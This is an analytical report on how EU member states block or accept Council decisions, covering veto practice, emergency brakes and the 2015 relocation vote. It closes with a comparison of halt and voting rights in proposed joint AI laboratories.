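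Older figures are hard to compare with these. *The 'Culture of Consensus' under Strain* (László, 2025) cites one estimate that about 80% of decisions were consensual in 1994–2006 and another of 90% for 1995–2010. The periods overlap so much that the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. László's own data, on 784 laws from 2015 to 2023, suggest that consensus largely survived the crises of those years, but that dissenters, mainly eastern states, increasingly acted in groups.

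The most frequent dissenters have changed over time. Until the mid-2000s they were the Nordic countries, especially Sweden. Britain then took their place, and was in the minority in 167 votes (16%) between 2010 and its departure. France was in the minority only five times in the whole period that von Ondarza and Stürzer studied. Since Brexit, Hungary has dissented most, followed by Poland and Bulgaria. Hungary and Poland mostly object to laws on migration, the environment, transport and social policy, whereas Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria are the most likely to resist spending. EUmatrix expected that even a modest change of course by Hungary could noticeably raise the level of agreement, and the country's change of government in 2026 will test this.

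These statistics miss much of the conflict. Haege notes in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* that the Council holds a formal vote only when it is sure the proposal will pass, so a proposal blocked by a minority never reaches the voting record. Haege is searching internal Council documents on every law proposed between 2004 and 2025 for such cases. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues write in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that the public record also covers only the vote on the final compromise and leaves out most decisions that are not laws.

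### Why an unhappy government might vote yes

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for the high level of agreement, and each predicts something besides a lack of opposition.

| Explanation | Why nobody votes against | What else the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a veto | The majority changes the text until every objector is satisfied | Majority voting in the treaty does not make laws pass faster |
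| Fear of being outvoted | The objector accepts a small concession while it can still get one | Laws open to majority voting pass faster than those that need unanimity |
| Vote trading | A government gives way on one law in return for help with another | Governments support laws they dislike, mainly when there are others to trade |
| Mutual accommodation | Ministers keep negotiating even after they have enough votes | Groups too small to block a law still avoid defeat |
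| Selection by the Commission | The Commission proposes only what governments are likely to accept | Most governments want change in the same direction from the start |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A government might accept a concession because it fears defeat, and the other governments might offer more than they need to because they expect to be in the same position soon.

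Some direct evidence suggests that the Council accommodates states it could outvote. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found that it rarely outvotes four or more states together, and found no case in which it outvoted all four members of the Visegrád Group (Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia). These four have only about 14% of the EU's population, far too little to block a law. Von Ondarza and Stürzer infer that negotiations continue when all four object, but that the others go ahead when only Hungary and Poland hold out. Another possible explanation is that the four seldom objected to the same law.

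### Testing the veto by its delays

The first two explanations in the table lead to opposite predictions about the speed of lawmaking. If governments really could veto everything after 1966, the treaty's voting rule shouldn't have affected how long a law took to pass.

Golub (1999), in *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, tested this on 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995, along with 56 older ones that the Council adopted in those years. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of the 1,262, 135 were still pending, and the Commission had withdrawn the rest. Golub used event history analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to happen and can include cases where it hasn't happened yet, so the slowest proposals still count. Golub also controlled for the number of members, the backlog of proposals and the role of the European Parliament.

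From 1974 to 1979, directives open to majority voting took on average 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. The median time from proposal to adoption also fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, a period when, according to historians, the Community was paralysed. Golub concluded that earlier writers had greatly overstated the effect of the Luxembourg compromise.

The advantage of majority voting then almost disappeared. For directives proposed from 1979 on, it shortened decision-making by only 13%. Golub blamed Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and fought her partners over the Community budget. But the "Thatcher effect" variable covers every proposal from 1979 on, so it can't separate her influence from anything else that changed around then, such as the recession after the second oil shock.

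The Single European Act of 1987 greatly extended majority voting but didn't restore the lost speed. It also gave the European Parliament a larger role, including a second reading of many laws, and Golub found that this made those laws take more than twice as long. After the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, directives open to majority voting slowed by a further 91%, which Golub saw as the possible start of a new veto culture. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimate is marginally significant and again comes from comparing one period with another.

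### The Paris summit of 1974

Most of the literature treats the 1970s as the veto's high point. In December 1974 the heads of government, meeting in Paris, announced that they would renounce the practice of making every decision depend on unanimous consent. If the practice existed and they meant to end it, majority voting should have become more effective afterwards.

*Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) looked for such a change in 1,616 proposals, 785 from the two years before the summit and 831 from the two years after, and followed each until January 1981. It also covered regulations and decisions, which made up most of the Council's business and which Golub had left out in 1999.

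Contrary to expectation, the Commission based fewer proposals on treaty articles that allowed majority voting after the summit. Majority voting also did not speed up decisions any more than it had before, so the summit appears to have had no effect.

This null result doesn't settle the dispute on its own, because it would also have occurred if governments had made an empty promise and kept using their vetoes. The evidence against a general veto comes from before the summit, when about 70% of proposals were already open to majority voting and these were adopted faster than those that needed unanimity. Among proposals still under negotiation after three months, the rate of adoption was 70% higher for those open to a majority vote. Among those still under negotiation after a year, it was 125% higher. Majority voting multiplied the rate of adoption for directives by about five, although only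 a fifth of them were open to it.

Golub and Ovádek also examined the negotiations on 28 proposals to change import duties on farm products. The Commission could base each proposal on a treaty article that allowed majority voting or on one that nearly always required unanimity. It usually chose the article that allowed majority voting. The Council switched ten of eleven of those proposals to unanimity before the summit and nine of ten after it.

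This fits the idea of a veto culture better than the rest of the study does. Ministers needed unanimity to overrule the Commission on this, so even governments that preferred majority voting must have agreed to give it up. In 1975, for example, the Netherlands said it would rather keep the majority article but accepted the other one to reach agreement quickly.

The same case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a possible vote from that of a possible veto. Ireland opposed lower duties on several kinds of fish, and a senior Commission official reported that the prospect of a vote had made Ireland more flexible. Ireland gave way on fresh salmon, salted salmon and crawfish tails. But it obtained higher duties on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed, and the Commission dropped canned salmon from the list, probably to satisfy Ireland. Italy had bitter oranges removed,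 over Dutch and British objections. Ministers then adopted the text under the article that required unanimity.

### What the defenders of the veto culture reply

Anthony Teasdale argued in 1993 that the Paris declaration had changed nothing. In his account, governments rarely needed to invoke the Luxembourg compromise, and hundreds of proposals failed without a vote. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik similarly described the result as unanimity in practice, even where the treaty allowed majority voting. Days after the Paris summit, Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, assured Parliament that the leaders had not agreed to change the practice. He had reason to say so because his party was divided over Europe and a referendum on membership was approaching.

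People who took part in the negotiations also thought the problem was real. Before the summit, officials from several countries agreed that governments were abusing unanimity. Golub and Ovádek admit that they can't fully explain why participants' impressions differ so much from their figures. But they point out that the Commission, in preparing for the summit, listed only five proposals open to majority voting that a veto threat was improperly blocking. That is far fewer than hundreds, even though the list covered a single moment and Teasdale was writing about fifteen years.

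They also question De Ruyt's counts of Council votes, which historians often cite as evidence that majority voting was rare. De Ruyt joined Coreper only in 1982, and Commission reports from the 1970s described majority voting as much more common. Even accurate counts would be a poor guide to the effect of a threat, because a government that expects to lose may settle before a vote is needed.

The strongest reply is that the threat of a veto may have changed what the Commission proposed. The Commission had little reason to put forward a law that it expected one government to block. Any law it held back is missing from both datasets and adds nothing to the average delay. The Commission could also weaken a draft before publishing it. A weak directive that passes in eight months looks efficient, even if the threat of a veto removed most of its content. These effects would be largest where the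 veto was most effective, so measuring delay is likely to understate the veto's influence.

The difference in speed may also partly reflect the subjects themselves. Governments wrote majority voting into the treaty for some subjects and unanimity for others, and they may have chosen the easier subjects for majority voting. Golub replies that important laws were subject to majority voting in the 1970s too. An earlier study by Samuel Krislov, Claus-Dieter Ehlermann and Weiler had found a sizeable number of "very important" and "fundamental" proposals up to 1981. But this doesn't prove that the two groups of subjects were equally difficult. Golub did not rank the directives by importance, because any ranking would be subjective, and accepts that vetoes may have held up a few crucial laws.

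The evidence on decision speed therefore rules out the claim that the veto had stopped majority voting from working altogether, but governments may still have respected each other's objections on a few sensitive subjects.

### Trading votes across laws

Fear of being outvoted can't explain why governments agree under unanimity, where any one of them can block a decision. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, studied this puzzle using 48 disputed proposals from around 2000, when the EU had fifteen members. For each disputed issue, experts had placed every government's position on a scale and estimated how much that government cared about the issue. König and Junge added the votes from the Council's minutes.

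If each government had supported a proposal only when it preferred it to the existing law, about 176 of the 720 votes would have been against. Governments cast 14 votes against. Of the expected votes against, 47 were on proposals that needed unanimity, but no government used its veto.

Some of the 47 may reflect errors in the experts' estimates, and in others ministers may have amended the proposal to suit the objector. König and Junge suggest that governments also traded support. A country that dislikes a fisheries law might accept it if others support the farm law it wants. The Council's structure makes this easy, because Coreper handles many subjects at once and each group of ministers deals with several laws in its own field.

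To test whether such trades were possible, they combined the proposals into random bundles of up to ten, either from the same policy field or from the same year. They repeated this a thousand times for each bundle size and calculated whether each government would prefer the bundle to the existing laws. Predicted support rose rapidly after only a few proposals were combined. When they replaced the governments' real preferences with random ones, bundling made little difference.

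The test shows that governments could have gained from trading, not that they did. All 48 proposals had passed, so it provides no evidence about failed attempts to trade. The predictions were right about economic and general affairs, where the model predicted the most agreement and nobody voted against. It predicted the least agreement in justice and home affairs, yet nobody voted against there either. That field had only two proposals, so this may be chance, but a habit of accommodation would produce the same result.

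The study also partly supports the idea that the Commission is selective about what it proposes. Where the experts could compare a government's position with the existing law, about 64% of positions favoured more European integration, 28% favoured the existing law and 8% favoured less integration. The Commission seems to have chosen subjects on which most governments wanted to move in the same direction, but it still made proposals that some governments had reason to stop.

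### The relocation vote of September 2015

In 2015 the Council outvoted four governments on a subject they regarded as vital. Hundreds of thousands of people were arriving in Greece and Italy by sea, and EU rules generally made the country of first arrival responsible for an asylum claim. That summer, governments agreed by consensus to move 40,000 asylum seekers to other member states. On 9 September the Commission proposed to move another 120,000 and assigned a number to each country. It wanted to take 54,000 of them from Hungary, but Hungary refused to be treated as a country in need of help, so ministers put those places in reserve.

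The treaty allows the Council to adopt emergency measures on asylum by qualified majority after consulting Parliament. Luxembourg, which held the presidency, would have preferred consensus but called a vote on 22 September. Hungary, Czechia, Slovakia and Romania voted against and Finland abstained. The four opponents together had only about a tenth of the EU's population. Poland voted in favour, breaking with its Visegrád partners.

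Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister, said at once that compulsory quotas would not apply in Slovakia while he was in office. Poland changed government that autumn and then refused to take part. Hungary held a referendum on the quotas in October 2016, in which almost all valid votes supported the government, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Hungary and Poland took in nobody, Czechia stopped after 12 people and Slovakia took 16. Romania, which had also lost the vote, took more than 700 of the about 4,200 people allocated to it.

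By the end of the two schemes, governments had moved about 34,700 people, some 22,000 from Greece and the rest from Italy. This was 22% of the original target of 160,000. Governments had meanwhile reduced their commitments to about 98,000, mainly by reassigning the 54,000 reserved places to Syrians in Turkey, and they met 35% of that lower number.

Open refusal explains only part of the failure. Hungary, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia together owed about 11,000 places, roughly a sixth of the shortfall of more than 63,000. Several countries that had voted for the scheme also took far fewer people than they had promised. The scheme was open only to nationalities whose asylum claims succeeded at least 75% of the time, which excluded many of those arriving in Italy. Arrivals in Greece fell sharply after the EU's agreement with Turkey in March 2016.

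Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the Council's September 2015 decision to relocate asylum seekers. They argued, among other things, that EU leaders had promised that June to distribute asylum seekers by consensus, so ministers had no right to vote by majority. The Court rejected this argument in September 2017, holding that the treaties set the voting rules and that a political commitment by the leaders can't change them. It also said that the small number of people relocated didn't make the decision unlawful, because it had to assess the decision on what the Council knew when it voted.

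When the Commission took Poland, Hungary and Czechia to court for not carrying out the decision, they argued that they were protecting public order and internal security. The judges ruled that a government could refuse a particular person on those grounds after examining that person's case, but could not use them to suspend the whole scheme. The judgment came in April 2020, after the scheme had ended, and imposed no fines.

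### From quotas to a choice of contributions

The majority had won both the vote and the court cases, but it didn't try compulsory relocation again. In May 2016 the Commission proposed a permanent system that would automatically redistribute asylum seekers when one country received too many. A state would pay €250,000 for each person it refused. The treaty allowed ministers to adopt this by qualified majority, but they kept looking for consensus and never passed it. In December 2017 Donald Tusk, the president of the European Council, called compulsory quotas ineffective and highly divisive. The following June, the leaders agreed that relocation would be voluntary.

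This is the clearest case of a majority holding back when it could have voted. The Court had confirmed that no government had a legal veto. But relocation depends on the cooperation of the outvoted governments, and the Union had been unable to enforce it in time under the first scheme.

The reform that finally passed in May 2024 changed what an outvoted government has to do. Under the Asylum and Migration Management Regulation, every member state must help countries under pressure, but it can choose whether to accept asylum seekers, normally pay €20,000 for each person it does not accept, or offer other support such as staff and equipment. A government that can't defend relocation to its voters can therefore pay instead of defying the law, and the payment is less than a tenth of the one proposed in 2016.

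Von Ondarza and Stürzer report that Viktor Orbán and Mateusz Morawiecki, then prime ministers of Hungary and Poland, repeatedly tried to move the reform to the European Council, where each would have had a veto. The other members refused, and the Council settled its position by majority vote. In response, Hungary and Poland blocked the leaders' joint conclusions on migration for several months, and the president of the European Council issued some of them in his own name. In justice and home affairs as a whole, the share of decisions with no votes against fell from 80% before Brexit to 70% afterwards.

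Hungary and Poland also voted against the final law. Orbán's government said it would neither take people in nor pay, so even letting states choose how to contribute did not guarantee that an outvoted state would comply.

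## How often each device was used and why so rarely

The table compares the devices and marks how reliable each count of uses is.

| Device | Who can trigger it | What they must show | What stops | For how long | Who decides next | Can the others go ahead? | Recorded uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain veto under unanimity | Any state | Nothing | The decision | As long as the state objects | The same ministers or leaders, if the state relents | Only by another legal route or outside the EU | 48 since mid-2011; depends on what counts as a veto |
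| Luxembourg veto | Any state with enough allies to block | A very important interest that the allies accept | A majority vote | As long as the allies hold | The Council | Not while the allies hold | Perhaps ten by 1981, a handful since; no register |
| Ioannina compromise, 1995–2004 | States with 23 to 25 votes | That they oppose the act | The vote | A "reasonable time" | The Council, by qualified majority | Yes, after more talks | Two; fairly firm |
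| Ioannina mechanism today | Eight states, or states with 19.25% of the population | That they oppose the act | The vote | A "reasonable time" | The Council, by qualified majority | Yes, after more talks | Unknown; no register |
| Criminal law brake | Any state | That the draft affects "fundamental aspects" of its criminal justice system | The draft directive | Up to four months | The European Council, by consensus | Yes, if nine states want to | None; firm |
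| Social security brake | Any state | That the draft affects "important aspects" of its system or its finances | The draft law | Up to four months, after which the draft fails unless the leaders send it back | The European Council, by consensus | No automatic route | None; firm |
| Foreign policy brake | Any state | "Vital and stated reasons" | A planned majority vote | No limit | The High Representative mediates, then the European Council can decide unanimously | No | None known; less firm |
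| Constructive abstention | Any state | Nothing, but it must make a formal declaration | Only its own duty to apply the decision | As long as the decision applies | Nobody, because the decision passes | Yes | Two, perhaps four |
| Benefits brake offered to Britain in 2016 | Any state | An exceptional inflow of workers and the strain it causes | Equal access to in-work benefits for new arrivals | Seven years | The Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes | None; firm, because it never took effect |

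The counts of zero for the criminal law and social security brakes are reliable because a government can't halt a public legislative procedure in secret. Counts of foreign policy vetoes are less reliable because researchers have to piece them together without public voting records, and the Carnegie Endowment suspects that governments also use the veto informally, out of public view. The Luxembourg veto is even harder to count because there is no register of its use.

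The table leaves out enhanced cooperation because it lets a group of governments go ahead rather than stopping a decision. Governments have used it six times, but when Encompass published *What can be done if a single government seeks to paralyse the EU*, no group had switched from unanimity to majority voting among its own members.

No government is known to have used any of the three treaty brakes in the seventeen years since the Lisbon Treaty took effect. Governments have, however, cast ordinary vetoes on foreign policy, enlargement and the budget. Heinz (2026) reports 48 of these since mid-2011, a little over three a year, and Hungary and Poland cast 28 of them.

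Even so, governments use the plain veto on only a small share of the occasions when they could. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, counts more than 150 points in accession negotiations at which a government could veto. This raises the questions of why governments generally block so rarely, and why a few of them use the plain veto readily but have not used the emergency brakes.

### Drafts softened in advance

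A brake could affect legislation even if no government uses it. If negotiators expect a government to suspend a directive over a particular clause, they have a reason to remove the clause first. The flexible wording of the criminal law directives fits this explanation.

*Not dead yet* gives an example of such a threat. If a draft violated the German constitution, the German government would probably not need to invoke the Luxembourg veto explicitly. It could tell its partners that its constitutional court would not allow it to carry out the decision. If they then changed the draft, nobody would record a veto.

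The record of the plain veto weakens this explanation. The veto is the most powerful device, so negotiators have the most reason to soften drafts where it applies, and there is some evidence that they do. Yet governments have still vetoed dozens of decisions. Softening a draft helps only when a government objects to its content. Cyprus did not object to the sanctions on Belarus that it blocked in 2020, so a softer draft could not have satisfied it.

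The criminal law brake may have gone unused partly because governments' objections to a criminal law directive tend to concern its wording, which negotiators can usually adjust.

Researchers could test this by comparing the directives that the brake covers with mutual recognition laws, which it doesn't cover. If the brake softens drafts, a lone objector should win more changes to the directives than to mutual recognition laws of similar importance. If a lone objector wins about as many changes to both, the flexible wording probably has another cause.

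### Protection by consensus

Governments may not need a brake if the majority rarely overrides anyone. *Not dead yet* gives two reasons why the presidency tries to accommodate every member. The Council has no permanent majority, so any government may be in the minority next time. A united Council is also in a stronger position when it negotiates with the European Parliament. The editorial describes the Ioannina mechanism as having little practical relevance, which makes sense if presidencies already do what it requires.

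Udvarhelyi's argument about shared principles of criminal law is a different version of this. In that argument, the blocking minority protects a government even if the majority is inconsiderate.

But the Council has become less consensual since 2022, and the brakes have remained unused. If consensus had been keeping governments from using the brakes, some should have used them as it weakened. EUmatrix found that dissent is concentrated in a few governments, so most may still have the protection they had before. But that doesn't explain why the frequent dissenters haven't used a brake, and Öberg's finding that majority rule drives decisions on criminal law also counts against it.

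The asylum dispute shows that governments want a brake when they can't get consensus. In September 2015 Hungary and Slovakia tried to take the relocation scheme to the European Council, which an emergency brake would have let them do. Asylum law has no such brake, and they failed, as Hungary and Poland did later with the migration reform. The treaty brakes may therefore be unused partly because they cover subjects on which governments have seldom faced a defeat they couldn't accept.

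Votes on criminal law directives are public, like those on other legislation, and could help show whether the brake was redundant. SWP's *EU Council Monitor* separates votes against from abstentions and from cases where a state did not take part because of an opt-out. If hardly any government has voted against a criminal law directive, the brake was probably redundant. If several voted against one and said it damaged their legal system, they had a reason to use the brake, so redundancy can't explain why they didn't.

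### The others going ahead

A government has little reason to suspend a law if the others can adopt it without the objector four months later. This fits the fact that nobody has used the criminal law brake, while governments do use the veto in foreign policy, where even a smaller group needs unanimous permission to proceed. Spain and Italy's defeat over the patent also showed governments that a blocker may gain little when the others can go ahead without it.

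If this were the whole explanation, governments would use the social security and foreign policy brakes more, since these give the other members no automatic way to continue. Governments have little occasion to use the foreign policy brake because ministers rarely plan a majority vote in that field. The rare use of the social security brake is harder to explain, because without a count of the drafts a government could have stopped with it, nobody can tell whether governments chose not to use it or rarely had the chance.

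Governments also use the plain veto when they know the others can act anyway. In 2022 Hungary blocked the EU from leading a resolution on UN monitoring of Russia's human rights record, and the other 26 members presented it themselves, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban is gone. Now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026). Keeping the EU's name off a resolution, or getting attention at home, may be reason enough for some governments to use the veto.

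The clearest evidence would come from a criminal law draft that fewer than nine other states wanted to continue with, because the objector could then stop it for everyone. If governments still did not use the brake in such cases, its weakness would not explain why they use it so rarely.

### The cost of objecting

A government that uses a treaty brake has to give a ground for its objection, which its leader may then have to defend to the other heads of government. A plain veto requires no reasons, which helps explain why governments looking for leverage prefer it. The eleven governments that wrote to the High Representative in September 2026 evidently thought that having to give reasons would discourage vetoes. In their letter, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they said that a consensus that prevents action leaves the Union with "legitimacy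 but no strength".

The cost explanation fits the Luxembourg veto best, since Britain held back in 1992 and 1993 for fear that a plea would backfire.

Governments that cast plain vetoes can also come under pressure from other members. FIIA, the Finnish institute, says that Hungary has repeatedly withdrawn vetoes when important member states pushed back hard. If most governments expect this pressure, the few that cast vetoes are probably those that mind it least or gain most at home from the quarrel. FIIA adds that other governments can learn from a blocker, and says that Poland followed Hungary's example between 2017 and 2023, as Slovakia has more recently.

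Hungary is also the main problem for this explanation. It accepted years of isolation over sanctions and Ukraine, so one more dispute would have done it little further harm. It could have suspended a criminal law directive at any time and apparently never did. More likely, it had too little to gain. Renewing the sanctions on Russia and paying the loan to Ukraine were both urgent, so Hungary could ask for a great deal in return for its vote. Few governments would have conceded much to get a directive on money laundering four months sooner.

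This suggests that leverage explains more of the pattern than the political repercussions of blocking do. Governments use the plain veto when the others urgently need a decision and cannot easily get around the objector. The likely repercussions then help determine which governments use it. Interviews or internal files could test this by showing how often ministers considered a brake, and whether they dropped the idea because they feared their colleagues' reaction or because they saw nothing to gain.

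### What a count of uses can't settle

A brake that has never been used may be either effective or useless. Governments would have no reason to use one that already led the Commission to drop every clause that might offend a member state, and they would not bother with a useless one. An increase in uses would be just as ambiguous. Governments might be vetoing more because vetoes get them what they want, or because their colleagues have stopped giving way to threats, so they now have to carry out those threats.

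The sample is also small. Governments could have suspended at least twelve draft directives on crimes and penalties, and they suspended none. If each draft independently had a one in ten chance of being suspended, the chance of suspending none of the twelve would still be about 28%. At one in five, it would be about 7%. So the brake isn't a routine tool, but twelve drafts are too few to show that governments have given it up.

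A count of vetoes gives a brief delay the same weight as a lasting blockade. Ovádek counts only two Greek vetoes, but Bruegel says Greece blocked North Macedonia's path to membership for almost 15 years. The best-known disputes may also be unrepresentative. *Hungary's Populist Government and the Contestation of EU Foreign Policy* (Monteleone, 2024) raises this question and examines Hungary's conduct at the UN General Assembly instead.

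Rebasti describes new "emergency brakes" in EU laws on spending during the pandemic, the rule of law crisis and the war in Ukraine. These give the European Council a role before the Council decides how to carry out the law. Governments bargained for these clauses, which is some evidence that they value brakes they don't use. But the value may lie in reassuring parliaments and voters, as it partly did with the criminal law brake.

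Studying what happened after the thresholds for the Ioannina mechanism fell on 1 April 2017 could show more about its effect than counting how often it was used. Groups of states between the old and new thresholds gained a right to further discussion that day, while smaller groups still had none. If the right matters, drafts that the newly entitled groups opposed should have taken longer to pass afterwards, or changed more, than drafts opposed by smaller groups. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that states lost the option of asking for a vote under the pre-Lisbon rules at the same time. They would also need to know who objected during the negotiations, which the public votes don't show. The internal Council documents that Haege is searching for blocked proposals might contain that information.

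## Halt and voting rights in proposals for a joint AI laboratory

In December 2026 seven EU governments began setting up a joint AI laboratory, but they have not yet created the body in which they would vote. Think tanks have proposed larger laboratories with more detailed rules. Their plans specify who must agree before a laboratory releases a model, but contain much less on who may interrupt the model's training.

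### The European laboratory launched in December 2026

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, describes a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

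EFAI's initial funding is more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The governments also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. Companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips in early 2025, according to *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. EFAI is therefore unlikely to train the largest models, at least at first.

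The founders want EFAI to have a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal entity through which several member states run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval. Until the consortium exists, no government has a vote in it or a right to halt a training run. The founders must also decide what say the companies get in return for their money. Both plans described below would deny companies a vote.

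### Who can pass and who can block under Forethought's plan

The research organisation Forethought published a much more ambitious plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, in January 2026. It is a work in progress, and Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong. The project would build AGI, which the plan defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

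The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, the most important chip producer, to make it easier for China to join later.

Voting power would be based on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, including non-members that refrain from training frontier models. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would not get a vote.

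Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions cover the values and behaviour that developers train into a model, its deployment, and the release of its weights (the numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model).

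The plan also includes a draft treaty in plain English, which keeps the two-thirds majority of votes for major decisions but omits the founders' condition. The table shows how much this omission matters, assuming that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares and that all shares carry votes.

| Who is in favour of a major decision | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Under the main proposal | Under the draft treaty |
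|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine founders, nobody else | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The US and seven other founders, nobody else | 65.1% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| The US, four other founders and all later shareholders | 92.5% | 5 | Fails | Passes |
| The US and later shareholders with 15% | 67% | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

Under the main proposal, any four founders can block the deployment of a model, even if they hold only 7.5% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the eight smaller founders together can't block deployment if the United States finds enough support among later shareholders. The United States can block any decision under both versions, because the rest of the world holds only 48% of the votes.

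The smaller founders' position could be weaker still, because Forethought doesn't explain how to count shares without votes. The plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, which suggests that every share counts towards the total. If so, each share a company buys makes a two-thirds majority harder to reach. But if only shares with votes count, the American percentage rises. Before any outsider had bought in, the founders' 67% and the reserved 10% would be the only shares. The United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision by itself under the draft treaty, which omits the founders' condition that would prevent this.

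### Training by simple majority, with a kill switch for each founder

Neither version lists starting, continuing or interrupting a training run as a major decision, so the general rule applies. The United States could order any of the three with its own votes, and the other founders could not outvote it to start or stop a run.

The draft treaty gives members some indirect influence. Choosing the company that develops the AI is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The project must also follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures, and adopting it requires the same majority. Members could use the policy to require a pause when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, but the draft doesn't say who would decide whether it had. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so a pause that the policy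 required might itself need a two-thirds majority if the United States disputed it.

The rule on training outside the project has a similar gap. Members may train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations only if the project approves and they accept checks that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. Approval isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could apparently vote through its own application, although it would still have to accept the checks.

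Under Forethought's main proposal, half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The switches are meant to deter the United States from taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

The wording most naturally means that each leader could use a switch alone, although it could also describe a switch that needs several leaders to act together. If each could act alone, New Zealand, with less than 2% of the votes, could shut down a training run. It wouldn't need to give a reason, and Forethought doesn't limit the switch to an attempted seizure. A government could use it because it feared a model was becoming dangerous, or because it wanted a concession on something else.

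The plan has no rule for restarting training after a halt, so the United States could decide the same day, under the general voting rule, to resume. New Zealand could then use the switch again, since the plan does not limit how often a founder may do so. The vote and the switch would conflict, and the outcome would depend on who controlled the equipment. The United States might be able to disconnect the switches in the half of the data centres that are on its territory, where they would be most needed against a seizure.

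A second safeguard could make a restart much harder. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt model weights and distribute parts to the founders, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. Forethought doesn't say whether this includes the weights of a partly trained model, which a laboratory saves at intervals so that it can resume after a breakdown. If it does, and a shutdown leaves only the encrypted copies, six founders would have to agree before training could continue. One founder could stop the run and, with three others, keep it stopped, even if the United States had a majority for continuing.

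The draft treaty contains neither the kill switches nor the divided weights. It does place half of the computing power outside the United States, and a government can usually cut off a data centre on its own soil, whatever a treaty provides. But only founders that host a data centre could do this, and it might not stop a run that used only American data centres.

Several of the smaller founders would also have influence through the chip supply. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell them to China instead. Such threats could help them win better terms when the project begins, but would do little to stop a run in progress, because the laboratory would already have its chips.

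Forethought accepts American control over most decisions because it doubts that the United States would join otherwise. It also wants the project to be far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down, and argues that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. But under its voting rule, the United States would decide whether to pause. The smaller founders could bring about a pause only through the switches, which Forethought designed for a different purpose.

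### Stopping a run at a "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Centre for Future Generations' full plan. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, most of it for data centres. The founding members would include EU states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council can create one by qualified majority, so no single EU government could veto the laboratory's creation.

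A board of political representatives would have ultimate control. Each country would have one representative, with votes partly weighted by how much it had invested, and the Commission might have a seat to break ties. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold, so nobody can yet work out which countries could block a major decision.

The board would approve significant decisions on scaling, such as a move to much larger models, and on making models available to others. A committee of independent experts, the Scaling and Deployment Board, would propose these decisions. An executive director would run the laboratory day to day, and the member states would have no say in that work. Petropoulos and colleagues want to avoid political interference, such as governments favouring projects useful to their own industries.

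This arrangement makes a training run easier to prevent than to stop. A large enough minority could block a major scale-up by denying it a supermajority. Once the board had approved the scale-up, the director could presumably pause or resume the run as part of daily management. If the board wanted to stop the run against the director's wishes, it could appoint a new director or take a new decision on scaling. A new scaling decision would probably need another supermajority. The minority that could have prevented the run would then be unable to end it, even if it learned something alarming halfway through.

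The plan has no separate procedure for an urgent halt, but two of its documents could provide one. The Safety and Security Framework would set stricter standards as models became more capable, and the expert board would share responsibility for making sure staff followed them. The Responsible Governance Plan would specify in advance how the laboratory's oversight should change when AI reached certain thresholds. The member states could use it to give themselves a halt right later, without having to agree on one at the start. Someone would still have to certify that a model had crossed a threshold.

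Another clause could discourage governments from using such a right. The laboratory could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, in extreme cases, expel it. Grounds for expulsion include deliberate obstruction of the laboratory's mission. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as the kind of problem existing institutions can't deal with. The EU has no comparable sanction for obstruction. A member that repeatedly stopped training over a real danger might look much like an obstructive one, and the plan doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

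The laboratory could require a supermajority of both the full membership and the founding members for strategic decisions, including changes to how it operates. This resembles the condition that Forethought left out of its draft treaty. It would protect the founders as a group, but a single founder could still be outvoted.

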